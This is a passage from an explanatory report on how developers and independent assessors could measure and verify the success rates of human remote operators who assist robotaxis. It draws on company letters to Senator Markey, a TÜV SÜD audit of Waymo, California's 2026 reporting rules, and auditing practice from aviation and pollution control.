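Reviewer mistakes also increase the number of sessions needed. If reviewers wrongly mark 1% of correct answers as errors, the measured rates become about 3% and 2%, and the developer needs about 3,900 sessions per period to detect the original improvement. Reviewers' standards may also drift over time. A developer can check for this by including some old sessions in each new batch without telling the reviewers.

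The main limitation, as with any random audit, is that nearly all of these sessions are routine. A rising error rate on routine requests is still a useful warning that operators are overworked or that a new screen confuses them. But a developer that uses a falling rate to claim more credit assumes that performance on demands has also improved.

### When a falling count is bad news

A count of errors can fall because auditors review fewer sessions. If they find 40 errors in 2,000 sessions one quarter and 20 in 1,000 the next, the count halves but the error rate stays at 2%. Published counts can also use different definitions. Education Week reported in early 2026 that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations by Waymo vehicles since May 2025, while Claims Journal reported six in November. The two figures presumably cover different periods or kinds of event.

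Counts of mistakes that operators report themselves are even easier to misread, because they also depend on what happens to people who report. The letters to Markey show that companies treat errors quite differently.

| Company | What follows an operator's error | Protection for people who report problems |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Instant decertification, then remedial training before returning to live work | None described |
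| Tesla | Temporary removal from duty for coaching if an audit finds a knowledge gap | Operators who report fatigue may stop working |
| May Mobility | Counselling and a simulation of the event; dismissal if repeated correction fails | Measures to manage fatigue are non-disciplinary |
| Aurora | An investigation of the cause, which may lead to changes in tools or processes | Non-retaliation policy for reports of safety concerns and fatigue |

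Waymo's instant decertification prevents an agent who has misunderstood a rule from repeating the error, which could otherwise happen within minutes. But it also gives agents a reason not to report their own mistakes. If auditors checked 1% of sessions, an unreported mistake would have a 99% chance of going unnoticed unless something else drew attention to the session. Aurora's approach seems more likely to produce reports. However, Interiano describes protection for employees who raise safety concerns, and does not say whether it also covers people who admit their own errors.

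Aviation has tried to solve this problem by protecting people who report. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports to NASA since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Denmark introduced confidential, non-punitive reporting for air traffic controllers in 2001. According to the figures usually quoted, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

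Most of the increase must have come from Danish controllers reporting events they would previously have kept to themselves, since they can't have become 60 times more dangerous in a year. How much the protection contributed is uncertain, because Denmark also made reporting compulsory. Remote operators might respond less strongly to such protection, since their employers already record what they do.

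A developer can measure how willing its operators are to report errors by checking what share of the errors found in a random audit they had already reported. Suppose operators report 40 errors in one quarter, and the audit suggests that they report 40% of all errors. The true number is then about 100. If they report only 22 in the next quarter, but the audit suggests that their reporting rate has fallen to 20%, the true number has risen to about 110 even though reports have nearly halved.

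### From near misses to a success rate

Neither near-miss counts nor crash counts alone can give a success rate, because they leave out the situations that operators resolved without incident. The count of failures is also incomplete. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the recorded cases are a small fraction of the total, because school buses in many other places have no enforcement cameras.

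Two independent searches can be used to estimate how many failures both missed. Waymo's monitoring found a pass on September 22, 2025 that did not lead to a citation, so the company does not depend entirely on cameras and police. Suppose its monitoring finds 12 passes in a city and the buses' cameras find 20, with 8 passes on both lists. Monitoring found 8 of the cameras' 20, or 40%. If it found 40% of all passes, there were 30 in total. The two lists contain 24 different passes, so both searches missed about 6. The number missed would be higher if some passes were hard for both to detect, for example in heavy rain.

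The developer would still need to know how many loading buses its vehicles encountered. Koopman notes that tracking apps already show where school buses are. A developer could match those positions and the times of stops with its vehicles' routes to count encounters that the vehicles failed to recognise. If there were 6,000 encounters and 30 passes, the vehicles and operators together would have failed 0.5% of the time. To calculate a rate for the operators alone, the developer would have to separate the encounters in which a vehicle requested help from those it handled by itself.

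## How independent assessors could check the figures

Developers hold most of the evidence about their remote operators, and they decide how to count it. An assessor outside the developer's control could check both the evidence and the counting. The closest public example is a 2025 audit of Waymo by TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company.

### What TÜV SÜD checked at Waymo

The audit took several months and covered Waymo's remote assistance programme and how the company manages its safety case. For remote assistance, the auditors examined training and working practices, and spent several days watching operations on site. They compared the programme with a best practice on remote assistance from AVSC, an industry consortium, and Waymo says they confirmed that its policies and practices followed it. For the safety case, they reviewed policy documents, interviewed staff and compared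 the company's process with another AVSC best practice and an international standard, ISO 15026-2.

An audit of this kind can establish that agents receive the training the company describes and that staff follow the written procedures, but it does not measure how often agents succeed. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the purpose was to verify the company's "methods and processes". The agent's wrong answer in Austin a few weeks into 2026 does not show that the auditors were careless, because a properly trained agent who follows every procedure can still misread a bus's signals.

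Watching agents at work for a few days could not have produced a success rate either. Suppose again that a fleet raises 40,000 requests a week and one in 10,000 is a demand. With 70 agents on duty around the clock, an auditor who sat beside one of them for three eight-hour days would see about 80 requests and have less than a 1% chance of seeing a demand.

Waymo announced the result without an error rate or response time. Only the full audit report could show whether TÜV SÜD measured either. It could also show whether the auditors opened records of past sessions, who chose those records, which control centres they visited, and what problems Waymo had to correct before it passed. Waymo also did not say in the announcement whether its safety case credits remote operators with reducing risk. If it does not, the auditors had no credited intervention rate to check.

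### What California requires

California's new rules took effect on April 28, 2026. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a safety case to describe response times, average and maximum latency, and the tests that show remote operations still work with those delays. Requiring a maximum improves on the letters to Senator Markey, in which no company gave a worst case, but the maximum applies only to the transmission delay. A developer could apparently meet the response-time requirement with an average, and does not have to state how often operators succeed.

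California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) receives a description of the safety case and its evidence, and may consult outside experts when reviewing them. A testing permit lasts two years, and the developer must submit a description again to renew it. A permit for commercial service does not expire, and the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires its holder to update the description only when applying to make certain changes, such as operating in a new area or raising the vehicle's top speed by more than 15 mph. Doubling the number of vehicles per remote operator is not one of these changes, although it could make answers much slower. Companies must explain how they decide how many agents to have available, but the rules set no minimum.

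Companies must also report several kinds of event. The table shows what a driverless commercial service has to submit.

| Report | Events that count | When the company reports | What it could show about remote operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Crashes that NHTSA's reporting order covers | Within days or monthly, depending on the crash | Little, unless the company mentions them |
| Immobilisations | A vehicle stuck in a traffic lane until a person retrieves or drives it | Quarterly | Cases in which remote assistance failed to clear the lane |
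| System failures | A person in the driver's seat takes over after a malfunction | Quarterly | Nothing, because the seat is empty |
| Hard braking | Sharp braking on roads with limits of 35 mph or more | Only during testing | Possible missed demands |
| Police notices | A traffic violation alleged by an officer | Within 72 hours, or 24 if urgent | Wrong answers that an officer happened to see |

Collision reporting began immediately, and police notices began on July 1. According to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reports for vehicles in testing began on August 26, and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30.

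The immobilisation reports are the most useful for assessing remote operators. Before these rules, the DMV learned about stuck vehicles only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies now report how many minutes each vehicle was stuck, whether remote assistance tried to move it, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. But they have to report a vehicle only if someone had to retrieve or drive it, so they can leave out one that blocks a lane for 20 minutes before a remote agent gets it moving. During the San Francisco blackout, at most 64 of Waymo's 1,593 long stops would have met this condition.

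California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* lists "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" as one way to remove a vehicle, although such a case seems to fall outside the rule's definition. One company might report these cases while another leaves them out, so an assessor would have to ask each company how it interprets the form.

Inside Global Tech notes that the Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxis still apply. The commission's stoppage reports include vehicles that drove on after remote guidance. An assessor with access to both sets of reports could calculate what share of long stops ended without anyone going to the vehicle, but not how many ended in time to prevent harm.

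It is less clear what the public will see. DMV's director, Steve Gordon, said in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that the rules would improve transparency. The rules end the disengagement reports that the department published every year, most recently with California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), and do not require it to publish the reports that replace them. Companies must supply a redacted version of what they submit and justify the redactions, and the public may be able to obtain that version through a records request. California Legislature's *AB3061*, a bill from the 2023–2024 session, would have required DMV to publish companies' reports in an open electronic form.

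DMV can also ask for evidence after something goes wrong. In November 2026 it barred Waymo's vehicles from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The vehicles had repeatedly driven into active work zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. To get the restriction lifted, Waymo has to submit data describing how it has dealt with the problem. DMV could also ask whether the vehicles requested help before they entered the work zones, because if they did not, better remote assistants would have made no difference.

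The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles addresses remote operators more directly, including interactions with them after a major failure among the events that manufacturers report to the authorities. That would still not cover an error like the one in Austin, where nothing on the vehicle had broken. Neither set of rules applies to warehouse robots.

### An assessor's procedure

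An assessor would need much more than these reports contain to check, for example, a developer's claim that its operators clear a blocked lane in time in 99% of demands.

Before anyone opens the data, the two should agree in writing when a demand starts, how long the operator has, how to count a request that the vehicle withdraws, and what result would reduce the credit. They should give the regulator a dated copy so that neither can change the definitions later. Definitions can greatly change the measured failure rate. Vay's remote drivers failed once every 78 km or once every 7,100 km, depending on what counted as a failure.

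The assessor then needs the complete log, because a selection chosen by the developer could be misleading even if every item in it were genuine. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise lost its permit after claims that it had paused a video of its October 2023 crash before the part where the vehicle dragged the pedestrian. To check that nothing is missing, the assessor can pick 300 requests at random from the vehicles' memory and look for each one in the control room's log. If all 300 are there, the assessor can be 95% confident that the log omits no more than about 1% of requests.

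Neither record will include cases where the vehicle needed help but didn't request it. To find them, the assessor should compare the log with crash reports, police notices, emergency dispatch records and, for school buses, camera footage. The assessor should get this evidence directly from the police, dispatchers and school districts wherever possible. After a traffic stop in California, for example, the officer leaves the notice in the vehicle or with the company's staff, and the company forwards it to the DMV. If the company loses the notice, the DMV may never receive it.

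A developer may also have labelled some demands as routine requests, and a random sample is a poor way to find them. If the log contains 3 million routine requests and the assessor checks 3,000 without finding a demand, there could still be up to 3,000 demands among the rest. The assessor would do better to search for warning signs, such as a vehicle braking hard just after receiving an answer.

Re-scoring the demands that the developer did identify is easier. Suppose the log lists 1,000 demands, 4 of them failures, which would be enough to support the 99% claim. In the dispatch records, the assessor finds 6 more blocked lanes that no operator dealt with in time. Reviewers then re-score all 996 recorded successes, judging each answer before they see how the session ended, and find that 15 were wrong or late.

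| Evidence used | Demands | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's log | 1,000 | 4 | 99.6% |
| Log and dispatch records | 1,006 | 10 | 99.0% |
| Log and dispatch records, after re-scoring | 1,006 | 25 | 97.5% |

The lower 95% confidence limit for the last row is about 96.5%, so the assessor should let the developer claim no more than that, and less if the demands came in clusters. Even 96.5% could be too high, because some missed demands may not appear in anyone's records.

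Re-scoring only 200 of the 996 sessions would be quicker. If 3 of those were wrong or late, the best estimate would still be about 97.5%, but the sample would be so small that the assessor could defend only about 95%. Checking all 996 at ten minutes each would take one reviewer about 166 hours, or roughly a month, but would let the developer claim about 1.5 percentage points more credit.

The assessor can run its own unannounced drills for hazards that rarely appear in the log, and report the results separately. It should choose the scenes and times itself, so that nobody at the company can warn the operators.

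The assessor could test the emergency hotline in a similar way. Since July 1, 2026, California has required robotaxi companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. If dispatchers made 59 test calls at random times and staff answered every one within the limit, the assessor could say with 95% confidence that they answer at least 95% of such calls in time. Because most of these test calls would fall on quiet days, the assessor should also examine the call records from every surge. Random test calls would be likely to miss failures like the 53-minute call during the San Francisco blackout.

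### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Waymo presumably chose and paid TÜV SÜD, as companies usually do for voluntary audits. This arrangement gives assessors that want repeat business a reason to be lenient and companies a reason to avoid the strictest assessors.

Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a way to make pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, report more truthfully. Under the usual system, factories hired and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Judging whether a remote operator acted in time is less clear-cut than measuring emissions,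 but assessors would face the same incentives.

A regulator could copy this arrangement by charging every developer a fee and assigning assessors from an approved list. California's present fee of $3,275 for a deployment application would cover about a tenth of the cost of having two reviewers each spend 166 hours re-scoring the sessions above, which would be about $33,000 at $100 an hour. A regulator might also struggle to find enough independent assessors, because many of the people who understand these systems have worked for a developer or hope to.

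Whoever pays for the assessment, the contract should let the assessor publish its conclusion even if the developer dislikes it. Otherwise, companies might publish only the assessments they pass. The developer could ask the assessor to remove trade secrets, but the assessor should state what kind of information it removed.

### Records that no longer exist

An assessor cannot re-score a remote session if the developer has deleted its records. California requires companies to save a vehicle's sensor data from at least the last 30 seconds before a collision and keep it for three years, but has no such requirement for remote sessions. Its rules would not have required a company to keep the evidence from an event like the one in Austin, which involved no collision.

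A 30-second recording may also be too short. In the earlier example of a robotaxi stopped beyond a bend, the vehicle requested help at 12 seconds and an operator connected at 20. If another car had hit it at 50 seconds, the recording would have begun at 20 seconds and missed both the request and the wait for an operator.

May Mobility says it keeps recordings of its agents' screens but not the raw data streamed to them. An assessor could use a recording to check what an agent could have known, but would need the vehicle's own sensor data to find anything the screen didn't show, such as a pedestrian outside the picture.

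Outside evidence can take months to appear, as the school bus footage in Austin did. A company that deleted its session records after 30 days would have had no records to compare with most of that footage.

Storage cost is a weak reason to delete recordings. If each session lasts a minute and its video takes up 37.5 megabytes, 40,000 sessions a week would produce 78 terabytes a year. At $20 per terabyte a month, storing a year's video would cost less than $20,000 a year. Privacy is a better reason, because the recordings may show passengers and people in the street. A company could restrict who can watch them, or keep video only for possible demands and a random sample of other sessions. It should draw the sample before it knows how the sessions ended, and keep the written log for every session.

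### What the public could verify

Even after a thorough assessment, the public has to take the assessor's word for the result unless someone publishes part of it. Developers object that publication could reveal trade secrets, but several kinds of limited disclosure would reduce that risk.

| What is published | What outsiders could verify | What they would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail against a stated threshold | Whether the credit the developer claims is above the threshold | The assessor's data, scoring and calculations |
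| A range for each hazard | Which hazards operators handle badly, and large changes over time | The same, and anything that happens within a range |
| Exact figures after a delay | Whether past claims agree with crash reports and court records that have since become public | That current performance is no worse |
| Figures pooled across companies | Whether the industry as a whole is improving | That no single company is much worse than the average |

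A pass reveals very little to competitors, but how strong the evidence is depends on how many times the developer tried. If each assessment has a 5% chance of wrongly passing operators who are not quite good enough, a developer with such operators that commissions ten separate assessments has about a 40% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The assessor or regulator should therefore publish every result, including failures, along with the threshold and the software versions covered.

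Ranges are more informative, especially if they are narrow near 100%. A range of 95% to 98% could hide a fall in the success rate from 97.9% to 95.1%, which would more than double the failure rate. Ranges based on the failure rate, such as 1–2% and 2–4%, would show such a change.

Aviation has the most experience with pooling. In the United States, airlines share flight-recorder data and voluntary safety reports through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme, which the non-profit MITRE runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. The programme removes details that identify the airline or crew, and the agency has agreed not to use the data to punish participants. An airline can compare its own record with the combined figures but cannot see a competitor's record. The programme has helped airlines find hazards that none could have recognised from its own flights. The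 public sees only selected findings, though, and cannot use them to check any one airline.

MITRE also runs a partnership in which carmakers pool data about driver-assistance features. It has published results on how well automatic emergency braking prevents crashes, but those results do not rank the brands. A similar partnership for remote operators could at least give the industry the common definitions that May Mobility says are lacking.

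Pooling would protect robotaxi companies less well than it protects airlines, because there are so few robotaxi companies. If only two took part, each could subtract its own figures from the total and learn the other's. A large company's figures could also hide a small one's problems. If one company resolved 99% of 9,000 demands and the others resolved 80% of 1,000, the pooled rate would be 97.1%. That rate would badly mislead someone deciding whether to ride with one of the smaller companies.

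An assessor could also combine these options by publishing a pass or fail for each hazard immediately and the exact figures 18 months later. Outsiders could then check whether the developer had deserved to pass.
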